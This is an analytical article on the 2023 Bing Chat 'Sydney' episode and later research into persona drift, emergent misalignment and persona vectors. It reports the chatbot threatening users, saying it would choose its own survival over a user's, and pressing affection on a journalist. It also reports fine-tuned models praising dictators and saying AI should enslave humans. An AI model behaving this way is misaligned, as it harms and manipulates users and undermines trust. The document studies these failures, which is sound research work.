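In April 2026, Parakhin, by then chief technology officer of the e-commerce company Shopify, described negative feedback of exactly the type he had previously denied. In Latent Space's podcast *Shopify's AI Phase Transition*, he recalled that some users in India had thought the chatbot was a prank, with people writing the replies, and had then complained that it was "gaslighting" them.

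The two statements don't prove that he misled anyone in 2023, because he did not say in 2026 when the complaints had reached him. He may have been remembering posts he first read after the scandal. But in the same 2023 exchange, he mentioned that he had shared a couple of old links the day before and found the discussions interesting. So he had seen some reactions from the trial by then, though it isn't clear whether they were complaints.

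A more important uncertainty is which model the testers were using. Parakhin said that the first version ran on Megatron-Turing, a language model Microsoft built with the chip company Nvidia, and that later changes were gradual. A Microsoft spokesperson quoted in Fortune (2023) described the chat feature in India as "based on earlier models". According to the encyclopedia article *Sydney (Microsoft)*, Microsoft began testing a version with an early GPT-4 in India in the winter of 2022. Gupta's post of 23 November could date from before or after that change.

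If Gupta was talking to an older model, the hurry over GPT-4 can't be the whole explanation, because the chatbot was insulting people before GPT-4 arrived. If it was GPT-4, Microsoft had almost eleven weeks of public warning about the system before launching it.

### "A little bit edgy"

The bad temper may have had an older source, which would fit another of Parakhin's remarks on the podcast. He said it "wasn't by accident" that Sydney was Sydney, and that his team had put a lot of effort into shaping its personality. He had brought the practice from the Russian internet company Yandex, where he had worked on a digital assistant called Alice. He said Sydney was "a little bit edgy" because the team had learned from experiments that a chatbot should be polite but slightly on edge, which "draws people in".

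Earlier accounts make the persona sound like an accident. *Sydney (Microsoft)* states that the model "internalized" its code name during training. In a February 2023 post, Microsoft described a style it had not intended. It also wrote that it had not fully envisioned people using the chat for "social entertainment", which is hard to reconcile with its own staff having built a personality to draw people in.

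Much of the conflict is resolved if the name, the everyday manner and the threats had different origins. Microsoft did not want users to see the name, since the hidden rules forbade the chatbot to disclose it. The manner looks designed, because in Roose's transcript nearly every reply ends with an emoji from the start, and the chatbot expresses surprise, pride and hurt before he provokes it. The threats look unintended, because Microsoft ran a filter that removed many of the worst messages. Parakhin said only that the personality was "not fully" emergent, which allows for some behavior that nobody had planned.

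A designed personality could still have made the threats more likely than if the chatbot had been written as a plain search tool with no feelings to hurt. In the human writing from which the model learned, characters who love praise and want people to like them often also sulk or lash out when people don't. Someone who writes a chatbot to be charming and slightly touchy may get the sulking and lashing out too.

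It is difficult to trace Bing Chat's provocative personality to its published rules, which asked for positive and entertaining responses and did not ask for provocative ones. But Parakhin tweeted in 2023 that the real prompt would also have included sample exchanges, which the leaked text lacked, and one user later extracted what appeared to be such a sample. The personality may have come from those samples or from the fine-tuning data. Gwern thought that Microsoft had probably put GPT-4 into an existing chatbot project and trained it on dialogues from the company's earlier bots, which included small talk and emoji. In that case, Microsoft would have developed the persona on a weaker model and then applied it to a much more capable one. This is a guess, though Parakhin's account of gradual changes since Megatron-Turing makes it more plausible.

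Parakhin was in charge, so he is a good source on whether his team worked on a personality, but a less reliable one on how well the result matched the plan. The interviewer had asked for fun anecdotes, and by 2026 Sydney had admirers, so he could claim some credit. In February 2023, by contrast, the press was calling the chatbot unhinged, and Microsoft had strong reason to stress what it had not intended.

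One of his tweets from 2023 supports the later account. He wrote that the team could make Bing "very interesting and creative" or "very grounded", but that getting both was very hard. The team evidently wanted Bing to be interesting.

### Reading about itself

The last proposed cause is web search. Microsoft confirms, on a support page for a later version of the product, that the top search results go into the model's context. If the top result is an article about a hostile chatbot called Sydney that threatens people who expose its rules, the model becomes more likely to produce threats when writing as a chatbot with that name.

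Gwern stressed that Bing Chat's web search created a feedback loop. Users posted screenshots of their conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the search engine found the articles, so the web served as the memory the chatbot lacked. Each strange conversation published made similar ones slightly more likely.

The loop should have made the chatbot hostile toward the people named in the coverage, and it did. The chatbot called von Hagen a threat after finding his tweets, and it told Piltch that von Hagen and Liu had harmed it. Its early complaint to Roose about hackers is probably another example. Roose had mentioned only that its code name was widely reported, and the chatbot added that somebody had tricked it into revealing its rules.

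The loop should also have made outbursts more frequent as coverage grew. Most of the known cases date from 12 to 17 February, just after the first articles about the rules. But more people were also using the chatbot by then, and more journalists were hoping for an outburst, so the timing is poor evidence for any one cause.

Outbursts could occur without hostile coverage. There was none for Gupta's chatbot to find in November 2022, and the Reddit user's quarrel was about a film. Nor did hostile coverage always lead to an outburst, since the chatbot gave a friendly answer when Thompson asked about von Hagen. Search results seem to explain whom the chatbot was hostile to, and over what, better than why it was hostile at all.

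### Several causes at once

The circumstances differed a good deal between the cases in which the chatbot turned on somebody or would not let go.

| Case | Long chat before the change? | Quarrel to continue? | Text about itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta | Unclear | Yes, over another robot and a complaint | No coverage existed yet |
| Reddit user | No | Yes, over the date | None reported |
| Von Hagen | No | No | Yes |
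| O'Brien | No | Critical questions | Possibly |
| Roose, declaration of love | Yes | An earlier one, since patched up | Possibly |

None of the three circumstances is present in every row. The chatbot's training and persona were presumably much the same for everyone who used it in mid-February, so they can't explain why it threatened von Hagen but complimented Thompson, who asked about the same man. Conversation length, quarrels and search results can help explain that difference, but not why ChatGPT rarely threatened its users, who also argued with it for hours.

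These causes could therefore have worked together. Unfinished training would have left hostile replies fairly likely once a conversation became unusual. A touchy persona would have given the chatbot something to be hostile about, and an argument, a leading question or a news story could then have triggered the hostility. For von Hagen, the trigger would have been his tweets together with his question about harm, and for the Reddit user, the dispute over the date. The replies Roose received took more time and much more encouragement to produce. How much each cause contributed is unknown.

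Microsoft and OpenAI hold records that could help answer some of these questions. The training records would show whether the February model had been through RLHF and whether its sample dialogues were edgy. The full metaprompt would show what the leaked version left out. Microsoft's logs contain the exact text the model received before each reply, including speaker markers and search results, so an engineer could quickly check whether Parakhin's tagging issue occurred in the Reddit user's conversation. The logs would also show what share of replies were hostile at the first, fifth and fifteenth turns. Neither company has published any of these records, and Microsoft hasn't released the feedback from India and Indonesia.

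## Did people at the time see a malfunction, a performance or a warning?

People in early 2023 did not have the companies' records, so they had to interpret Bing Chat's threats from screenshots and transcripts. Some saw a fault in a text predictor, others a role the model had picked up from stories, and others a warning about later systems. A smaller group thought the chatbot might have a mind. Several of the most quoted people held more than one of these views.

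### Probable text

Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at UNSW Sydney, wrote in *Gaslighting, love bombing and narcissism* that chatbots work like a phone's auto-complete and "respond with what is probable, not what is true". On this view, a threat to ruin a user is the same sort of error as insisting that the year is 2022, and neither statement reflects anything the program believes or plans.

A commenter on Hubinger's *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned* made the argument more carefully. A model can write that it is thinking about ways to kill someone without any computation inside it representing the person or ways to kill them. In the commenter's view, real evidence would be text that led to somebody's death, or was at least optimized to do so.

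One reply was that people who aren't trying to kill you very rarely say that they are, so the statement should be treated as some evidence of intent. That reasoning applies to people, but a language model can also produce the statement because its training data includes thrillers. A better reply came from a participant who would have bet fairly strongly against any real intent behind the threats but knew of no principled way to tell a model's "hallucination" from planning. Nobody could inspect Bing Chat's internal workings well enough to rule planning out.

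The malfunction reading also only partly explains Bing Chat's threats, because its polite answers were probable text too. Walsh guessed correctly that the chatbot ran on GPT-4, and he reasoned that a more capable model would be better at making things up. His reasoning explains the chatbot's error about the date better than it explains the threats.

Walsh thought the malfunction could do harm. He expected unreliable search chatbots to make truth "an even more intangible concept", and he complained that users could easily get past the guardrails. Chloe Xiang, in a Vice article quoted by Document Journal (2023), was more dismissive. She called AI models "fancy autocomplete programs" that are "really, really dumb", though a program that works by autocomplete isn't necessarily dumb.

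### A character from the training text

Holden Karnofsky, who had written at length about how AI might one day defeat humanity, considered in *What does Bing Chat tell us about AI risk?* whether the chatbot's behavior was a first sign of that danger. He had no access to the chatbot and relied on tweets and articles. His best guess was that it was acting out a kind of story from its training data and had not developed its own goals through trial and error. He added that acting out a story could be dangerous too.

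Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) worked out this reading in detail in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They wrote that there is "no-one at home" behind the part a chatbot plays. One of their examples is Bing Chat's remark that it would probably choose its own survival over von Hagen's. The internet is full of dialogue in which characters say "I", and most of these characters are humans who want to stay alive. A model that continues humanlike dialogue will tend to write as such a character when somebody threatens it. Rejected lovers and AIs that attack people to protect themselves are also familiar characters in fiction, and a conversation can steer the model towards either role.

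They also warn against imagining the chatbot as an actor who has studied one role in advance. Suppose a chatbot plays 20 questions and has to think of an object. It gives answers that fit its earlier ones without having picked an object, and when the player gives up, it names something that fits them all. If the player regenerates that reply, the chatbot may name a different object. In the same way, the model begins a conversation with many possible characters, and each line rules some out.

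This fits the fact that the chatbot was hostile to von Hagen but described him warmly to Thompson. A program with a settled grudge would probably show it to both. But the difference isn't conclusive, because a deceptive agent would also tell different people different things, as Shanahan and colleagues point out in another context.

Their paper focuses on base models, and they say it is unclear how further training affects their account. Microsoft had fine-tuned Bing Chat, so the account may not fully apply to it.

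The three researchers explained the danger that Karnofsky only mentioned. They wrote that a chatbot that can send email or use a bank account can do real damage while playing a part, and that a user who has lost money will find "little consolation" in learning that it was only a role. Shanahan went further in *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024). When an assistant makes plans and carries them out by buying things or sending emails, he wrote, "there is little to distinguish role play from authenticity" in that narrow context. He still regarded a chatbot's claim that it wants to preserve itself as role play, because he thought it had no self worth preserving.

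### The hero's opposite

The performance reading can explain almost any output after the fact, by attributing a polite reply to the helpful assistant and a rude one to the rogue AI. Cleo Nardo's *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, a forum post of March 2023, went further by trying to predict which character would appear. Nardo claimed that once developers have trained a model to have a desirable property, users can more easily get it to show the exact opposite. The name comes from Waluigi, the villainous counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's video games.

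Nardo gave three reasons, which the post treats as versions of one explanation:

- Rules usually appear in texts where somebody breaks them. A forum that bans talk of pink elephants has probably had trouble with people discussing pink elephants.
- Describing a character takes a lot of information, but turning it into its opposite takes very little. Once a model has a detailed idea of "polite, honest and obedient", it only has to reverse the signs.
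- Stories pair heroes with villains, and a reader who has met the hero can often guess what the villain will be like.

Nardo then argued that the switch is mostly one way, from polite to rude. A rude remark rules out the polite character, but a rude character could be pretending when it makes a polite one. The longer the conversation, the more likely the rude character is to appear, and after that it stays.

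A commenter answered with a small calculation. Suppose that the friendly character is always polite, that the pretender is polite half the time, and that both are equally likely at the start. The chance that the first answer is rude is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25 per cent. But every polite answer doubles the odds in favor of the friendly character. After ten of them, the probability of a pretender is

1 / (2^10 + 1) = 1/1025,

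and even in an endless conversation the chance of ever seeing a rude answer is only 50 per cent.

Another commenter defended Nardo by pointing out that a model can process only a limited amount of text. If that limit is the last ten answers, the probability of a pretender never falls below 1 in 1,025, so a rude answer must come eventually. But after the first ten answers, the chance of a rude one is only 1 in 2,050 each time, and reaching an even chance takes about 1,400 more answers, far more than most people got from Bing Chat in one conversation. Most of the risk in the example lies in the first few answers, the reverse of Microsoft's account of long chats. Nardo conceded in the comments that the switch is not inevitable, since a model can also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever.

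Nardo's evidence from Bing Chat was that, in Hubinger's collection of examples, the chatbot turns rude but never becomes polite again. The wider record contradicts this, since Bing Chat reconciled with both Roach and Roose after quarrelling with them. People also probably tended to take screenshots at the nastiest point, which would make recoveries look rarer than they were.

The post ends by calling RLHF "an irreparably inadequate solution" to alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. One commenter objected that Bing Chat was poor evidence for this claim if, as many suspected, it had been trained with little or no RLHF.

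### Three different warnings

Hubinger, Connor Leahy and Stuart Russell all treated Bing Chat as a bad sign, but they inferred different things from it.

Hubinger's main conclusion was that the developers' fine-tuning appeared surprisingly bad, since many of the failures seemed new or worse than ChatGPT's. When commenters questioned the word "misaligned" in his title, he explained that he meant misaligned with what Microsoft and OpenAI presumably wanted. A chatbot can be misaligned in this sense without hostile aims, so someone who considers the threats simply a malfunction can agree with him. He also suggested that such failures might be harder to remove from larger models, but labeled this a hypothesis.

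Leahy, the chief executive of the AI safety company Conjecture, told Time that "Sydney is a warning shot". He said the system had access to the internet, threatened its users and failed in ways that nobody understood, while companies were racing to build more capable ones. He did not think Bing Chat itself was a reason to run for a bunker, but he called it "the type of system that I expect will become existentially dangerous".

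Leahy also said that training gives an alien system "a nice little mask" with a smiley face, and that an unexpected prompt reveals what is underneath. Shanahan and colleagues reject a similar picture. They argue that a threat shows the model can play disagreeable characters, but that a base model has no authentic voice for a prompt to uncover. Leahy's forecast doesn't depend on there being something behind the mask, because a capable system that plays unpredictable parts could be as dangerous as one with a hidden nature.

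Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the most specific claim about the model's inner workings. In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), submitted to a US Senate subcommittee in July, he described language model training as imitation. People choose their words to achieve goals, such as winning an argument or persuading someone to marry them. A model that learns to imitate those choices may also learn the goals, as separate "modes" that a conversation can activate. The model will then tend to choose words that serve the active mode's goal.

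His example was Bing Chat's declaration of love to Roose, and he did not mention the threats. He wrote that something in the conversation "appears to activate the 'marry me' goal", and the chatbot kept returning to it however often Roose changed the subject. He concluded that language models may be forming their own objectives and that "we have no way to find out what they are".

The transcript doesn't establish that Bing Chat had a goal, because a model that simply continues a pattern would also return to love after writing about it for pages. A system with a goal should change tactics when one approach fails, and Bing Chat did give a new argument each time Roose defended his marriage. But a rejected lover in a novel would say the same things, so a model imitating such scenes would produce them with or without a goal.

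Russell's view is closer to the performance reading than it first appears. The modes he describes, like Shanahan's characters, come from human writing, depend on the conversation and need not be consistent with one another. Russell and Shanahan disagree about whether something in the model pursues the goal or only the character seems to.

### Can an incident without serious harm be a warning?

The forum post *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm* argued that the time for calm was over. Its writer, who called the post mostly speculative, was struck by how intelligent the chatbot seemed and suspected that its childlike manner might disguise manipulation.

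One reader replied that Bing Chat was "scary in expected ways". He said GPT-3 could already play characters just as nasty, and the new model was about as capable as he had expected GPT-4 to be. The only lesson he saw, if any, was that Microsoft and OpenAI were more careless than one might have thought. He also doubted that the episode would work as an alarm, because nobody could easily use it to explain why AI might threaten humanity's existence, and people might draw the wrong lesson and fix the wrong problem. Another participant answered that the alarm had been ringing for years, and that Bing was "when a whole bunch of people finally heard it".

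These two could both be right. Specialists may learn nothing new from an event, even if it is how the public first hears of a problem.

In the thread under Hubinger's post, Gwern Branwen argued that a sceptic can always dismiss a warning shot. By definition, nothing terrible happens in one, so the sceptic can call it a minor bug that the company will soon patch. Gwern therefore thought that "warning shot" names a conclusion people reach, not a fact they observe. Someone who promises to take a risk seriously after a warning shot hasn't said what evidence would convince them.

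Someone in the discussion proposed a stricter test, under which a warning shot is one that fails to kill only because the shooter missed. Bing Chat would fail this test because it had no means of carrying out its threats. The episode looks more like a warning when judged by what the same behavior would do in a system with more tools, but that depends largely on whether such a system would act on its threats.

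People can escape Gwern's circle by saying in advance what would change their minds. The reader who found Bing Chat unsurprising did roughly this when somebody asked what would convince him that human-level AI had arrived. He described a system that could deceive people, plan far ahead and, without guidance, do something dangerous such as copying itself to a server it controlled.

### Free Sydney

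In a conversation IFLScience reported, Bing Chat wrote, "I think that I am sentient, but I cannot prove it." When Microsoft restricted the chatbot later in February, some users protested under the hashtag #FreeSydney. One compared the restrictions to cutting off a toddler's legs as it learned to walk.

The protest is a poor measure of how many people believed Sydney was conscious. There was a petition, and in the campaign posts that PiunikaWeb (2023) collected, some users complained about losing an amusing personality or a more useful product.

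A Reddit user quoted by Document Journal made the best case for taking seriously the possibility that Bing had feelings. The user argued that nobody definitively understands where consciousness comes from, so nobody can rule out that Bing had some of it, or that it "could really be in the kind of agony it simulates". The argument shows that we can't be certain, but it applies equally to a chatbot that never complains, so it gives no reason to read the threats as signs of pain. A model trained on human writing will produce claims of having feelings in the right context whether or not it has any. Document Journal also reports the suggestion that the hostility was a response to cruel treatment, but that does not explain Bing's hostility toward the polite user who wanted to see the Avatar film.

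In an opinion piece reprinted in The Star as *Is it time to start considering personhood rights for AI chatbots?* (2023), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Henry Shevlin wrote that no existing system was meaningfully conscious and that deleting one did it no harm. They worried about future systems that might be sentient. Denying such a system rights could amount to slavery, but granting it rights could sacrifice human lives to a machine that feels nothing. They advised companies not to build systems whose sentience is open to dispute. A letter in the Los Angeles Times, *AI bots with personhood rights?* (2023), called their wish to jump so far ahead "wrongheaded and disturbing".

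A philosopher writing in Fortune (2023) called machine sentience "a red herring" and said the pressing question was why people so easily imagine it. Shanahan and colleagues were similarly concerned that a vulnerable user who believes a chatbot has feelings can be emotionally manipulated. Russell also set consciousness aside, but for a different reason, arguing that a chess program beats a person because it plays better, whether or not it feels anything.

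### What each reading predicts

The readings lead to different expectations about two simple experiments.

| Reading | Ask about the same person in a new conversation | Give the chatbot email and other tools |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction | Threats come and go like other errors | Its threats say little about what it then does |
| Performance | The answer suits the character that the question calls up | It may carry out a threat if the story leads there |
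| Learned goals (Russell) | The goal returns when something activates it | It uses the tools to pursue the goal |
| Mind | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |

The first experiment only weakly distinguishes between the readings. The friendly answer Thompson got about von Hagen is consistent with a performance, but also with an error that didn't recur or a goal that nothing triggered. The second experiment would distinguish them better, but nobody could run it on Bing Chat, which lacked the necessary tools.

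The warning reading has no row because it concerns later systems and is compatible with most of the others. Karnofsky combined it with the performance reading. He did not think that Bing Chat posed even a remote risk of global catastrophe, but he was disturbed that nobody could clearly explain its behavior while companies raced to build larger models. He also expected it to act less strangely over time, because changing an AI's behavior is straightforward, and he feared that the improvement might falsely reassure people. Politer behavior from Bing Chat would have been equally consistent with a fixed malfunction, a better performance or an ignored warning.

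## What have later experiments shown about the causes?

Nobody outside Microsoft and OpenAI can rerun the conversations of February 2023. *Sydney Telling Fables on AI and Humans* (Milička and Bednářová, 2026) reports that the versions of OpenAI's models that produced the original Sydney are no longer available, and that OpenAI probably never offered them to outside programmers. Later experiments have therefore used other models, and their results apply to Bing Chat only to the extent that it resembled those models.

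### The evidence people had in 2023

*Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, an experimental paper published by the AI company Anthropic in December 2022, came up while the outbursts were in the news. The researchers had a language model write test questions, many of them a choice between two answers, and put them to a range of models. Larger models and those with more RLHF more often chose answers that expressed a wish for power or self-preservation. Gwern Branwen suggested that this might explain why Bing Chat was so vindictive toward people who had "hacked" it, because its model, GPT-4, was presumably the most capable so far.

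The paper only weakly supported that. By Gwern's own reading of the results, the two largest models chose the self-preserving answer about 60 per cent of the time before any RLHF, when random guessing would give 50 per cent. The finding about RLHF also fits badly with his theory that Microsoft had skipped it. The largest models in the paper tended to agree with whatever the user believed, while Bing Chat argued with a user about what year it was.

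Besides asking models to pick answers, researchers have since varied the conversation, the fine-tuning examples or the pretraining text while keeping the rest much the same. Some have directly altered the models' internal computations.

### Does a conversation pull a model out of its role?

Microsoft blamed long conversations for Sydney's behavior. The most detailed study of what a conversation does to a model's persona is *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026). It used Google's Gemma 2, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3, three models whose internals anyone can inspect.

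As a model writes, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, for each word, and similar kinds of text tend to produce similar activations. To locate the ordinary assistant persona among them, Lu and colleagues told each model to play 275 characters, including a consultant, a ghost and a pirate. Each character answered the same 240 questions under five differently worded instructions, for a total of 1,200 answers per character. Another model removed answers that were not in character, and the researchers averaged the activations of the rest. They also averaged the activations of each model answering without a role to play. They then subtracted the average of all the characters from this plain assistant average.

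The result is a direction called the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along it indicates how closely the model is keeping to its usual role. Consultants and reviewers lie near the assistant end, while ghosts and bards lie far from it. A separate analysis of how the characters differ from one another produced a similar direction in all three models, even though it did not single out the assistant.

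The researchers tested what moves a model along the axis by having other AI systems play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The models stayed close to the assistant end when helping with coding or writing. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI moved all three models well away from it. The messages that moved them included emotional confessions, requests for a particular literary voice, and pressure on the model to reflect on its own nature. One simulated user complained that the model was "still hedging".

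Roose's questions about a shadow self are of this kind, and von Hagen's single message is too, more loosely, but the Reddit user's question about a film is not.

These results support only part of Microsoft's explanation. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but for only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the one before. The models' position therefore depended mostly on what the user had just written, and less on how far they had already drifted. A long chat may be risky mainly because it gives people time to reach such subjects. The effects of length and content are hard to separate completely, because what a user writes at the tenth turn depends on the first nine.

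A model can also leave the assistant role without turning hostile. In another test, Lu and colleagues gave Qwen and the other models a role, then made a harmful request. The further a model had moved from the assistant end, the more often it complied, but the correlation was moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but models playing the demon gave more harmful answers.

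The researchers then tried holding the models in place. In a method they call activation capping, software checks the activations at several stages of the computation and corrects any that have moved too far:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the list of activations, v is the Assistant Axis (assumed to have length 1), ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along that axis, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the software adds 2v to h, which raises the position to 5.

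The researchers tested capping with prompts that tell a model to play somebody likely to help with a harmful request. Without capping, these prompts succeeded between 65 and 89 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers from Qwen and Llama by nearly 60 per cent without lowering their scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence.

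Some of their cases recall Bing Chat. A simulated user told Llama of a growing attachment, and the model eventually wrote that it had "never interacted with anyone like you before", much as Bing Chat told Roose that only he had ever listened to it. In another case, a prompt had turned Qwen into a dealer in inside information. Ordinary requests for explanations gradually brought it back toward the assistant end, and it then refused the next harmful request in half of the runs. Something similar happened when Roach asked Bing Chat for graphics cards and it apologized. When Roose asked it for help with a rake, it gave one sensible list, but the effect lasted no longer than that.

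Bing Chat's declaration of love probably fits these findings best. Its threats fit less well, because none of the drifting models in the published cases became hostile to its user. They became too agreeable, encouraging delusions, isolation and, in one conversation, suicidal thoughts. The three models were also well behind the leading ones, the users were simulated, and the models in the drift conversations had no system prompt, whereas Bing Chat had a long one.

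### System prompts, coding sessions and rude users

The missing system prompt matters because, in one version of the long-chat explanation, the operator's instructions influence the model less as the conversation grows. Li and colleagues tested this in 2024 by letting two copies of Llama 2 talk to each other. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), they found significant drift within eight rounds. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes the mechanism they proposed, attention decay, in which the model draws less and less on the opening instructions.

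Eight rounds is well short of the 15 questions Microsoft mentioned, and about where the Reddit user's conversation soured. The match may be a coincidence, since the models and instructions were so different. But the result makes it more plausible that Bing Chat's written rules could have weakened within a fairly ordinary conversation.

Some newer models also drift. In *ContextEcho* (2026), which covers 23 leading models from 10 organizations, some moved substantially away from their usual manner during long coding sessions. Coding conversations had kept the three smaller models in role, but those stopped at 15 turns. Inserting one short exchange of about 78 tokens (words or fragments of words) largely restored the intended manner, which suggests that the later text had outweighed the persona without erasing it. However, the models were continuing transcripts from elsewhere, so whether they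 would drift as far in their own sessions is untested.

Users' messages also tend to become ruder as chats continue. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) found insults or threats in 0.84 per cent of users' opening messages and 1.25 per cent of their twelfth messages. The rise was steeper among conversations that reached at least twelve turns, from 0.53 per cent at the second turn to 1.25 per cent at the twelfth, so it did not come from polite people leaving early. A chatbot that answered rudeness with rudeness would therefore look worse in long conversations even if length itself had no effect. Microsoft gave conversation length and the chatbot's mirroring of users' tone as separate reasons, and an analysis of its logs would have to account for both.

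It is less clear whether chatbots answer rudeness with rudeness. *How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight current models on harmless tasks in which the user became frustrated, then insulting and finally abusive over five turns. Each model went through 48 of these conversations. Gemini 3.1 Pro said unconditionally that it was ending the task in 24 of its final replies and GPT-5.6 Sol in 15, while four models never did. Claude Fable 5 objected to its treatment in 47 of 48 final replies but always remained available, and Grok 4.5 mostly kept working. Almost all the withdrawals came at the last turn, after the worst abuse.

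Guey and colleagues found that different models react very differently to the same abuse. A user's tone is thus at most part of the explanation for Bing Chat's behavior, and how its makers had trained it to respond in an argument probably mattered too. The study did not count insults or threats by the models, so its figures can't show how often a current chatbot retaliates.

### Can narrow training change the whole character?

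Gwern's theory and Parakhin's later account of an "edgy" persona both concern fine-tuning, and a 2025 result suggested that it matters much more than most people had assumed. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for computer code paired with answers that contained security holes. Nature later published a version of the work. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) recounts that a model trained this way starts praising dictators and recommending crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) adds that the model said AI should enslave humans.

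That statement is plainly AI-supremacist, though the new training examples were programming tasks. Betley and colleagues called the effect emergent misalignment.

How often the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers depended heavily on the questions. The rate was 20 per cent on eight selected questions, but only 6 per cent on 48 questions that the researchers had fixed in advance. People describing the result tend to quote the higher figure.

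Betley and colleagues also ran a control in which the training examples presented the same faulty code as material for a security course, and the misbehavior largely disappeared. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on secure code did not produce the misbehavior either. Somebody who hands over unsafe code without a warning is probably careless or malicious, and a natural interpretation is that the model learned to write as that sort of character on every subject.

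Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found support for this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They produced the same effect in GPT-4o by training it on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. After training on incorrect advice about car maintenance, the model suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank.

They also looked for what the bad training had changed inside the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a program that breaks a model's activations down into separate features (2.1 million in this case), each of which tends to become active on a particular kind of text. They compared the features' activity before and after that training, picked the 1,000 that had increased the most, and tested the effect of strengthening or weakening each one. Ten of these features strongly controlled the misbehavior. The researchers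 named the most effective one the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made an ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed the misbehavior in the badly trained versions. Training on about 200 harmless examples was enough to reverse the effect of the insecure code.

One of their comparisons, which bears on the dispute over RLHF, used a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before any bad training, it gave misaligned answers 7 per cent of the time, in a few narrow areas such as suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, and showed no general malice. So leaving out the safety examples did not by itself produce a hostile character. But OpenAI had still used a reward model to train it to answer every request, so it is a poor stand-in for a chatbot with no RLHF at all, which Gwern believed Bing Chat was.

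A language model may already be capable of harmful behaviour before anyone trains it on bad examples. Nadaf ran identical answers through the 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 twice, once after a system prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after one that described the same speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in the model's activations reflected only how the prompt had described the speaker. Removing this difference throughout a harmful fine-tuning run cut misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding it to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

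In this experiment, removing the difference also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior it was being trained on, so the method may have blocked more than a persona. When Nadaf repeated the comparison between insecure and educational code on this model, the versions trained on educational code misbehaved slightly more often than those trained on insecure code, in 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of answers against 1.8 to 5.2 per cent. The contrast that made the original result so striking may not hold for smaller models.

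### From bad code to a bad temper

None of these experiments trained a model to be charming and slightly touchy, which is roughly what Parakhin described. Anthropic's 2025 work on persona vectors is closer because it deals with character traits, including sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the researchers start from a plain-language description of a trait, obtain two groups of contrasting answers, and subtract the average activations of one group from those of the other. Adding the resulting vector strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait.

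*Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that the Anthropic researchers found a strong correlation between how far fine-tuning moved a model along such a vector and how much of the trait it displayed. They proposed measuring training data against the vectors to find suspicious datasets before training on them. In principle, an engineer with the February model and its sample dialogues, neither of which Microsoft has published, could use this method to check whether the dialogues had made the model more irritable.

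*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports that bad training strengthened features for sarcasm, manipulation and role play in every model tested, and weakened those for empathetic language and the assistant's identity. This description also fits Bing Chat when it misbehaved, though many different faults could produce the same behavior.

Such models also describe themselves differently. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), versions of GPT-4.1 trained on wrong trivia answers or insecure code rated themselves as considerably harmful, while the original models rated their own misalignment near zero. A model's remarks about its character can therefore carry some information about its training, which slightly weakens the view that Bing Chat's talk about itself was worthless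 as evidence. But Roose, unlike those researchers, had no set questions and no original model for comparison.

It is uncertain how much bad training data it takes to make a model misaligned. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), three models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice gave misaligned answers to between 27 and 35 per cent of unrelated prompts. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the training examples were ordinary chat, and only one of six models became clearly misaligned, with a misalignment rate of 18 per cent. Microsoft's sample dialogues were presumably mostly harmless, so a few edgy ones may have had little effect.

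Dilution may also hide the problem without removing it. *Knowingly Wrong* describes experiments by Dubiński and colleagues in which mixing in harmless data, or adding it afterwards, made models look fine on general tests, but the models still misbehaved when a prompt resembled the bad training examples. Bing Chat could have done well in Microsoft's tests and still turned hostile when a conversation resembled bad examples in its training data. This is a guess, because nobody outside the companies knows what was in the fine-tuning data.

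### Does text about hostile AI teach hostility?

Several people suspected in 2023 that Bing Chat had learned to talk as it did from fiction about rogue machines. Testing this properly requires pretraining a model from scratch on different text, which is expensive. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining*, using small models with 6.9 billion parameters each.

They trained four versions, the first on ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most discussion of AI, along with text about menacing non-human minds such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. They trained the other two on the ordinary text plus millions of documents written by other models, which made up about 1 per cent of the total. These included news articles, research papers and film plots, and showed AI systems behaving badly for one version and well for the other.

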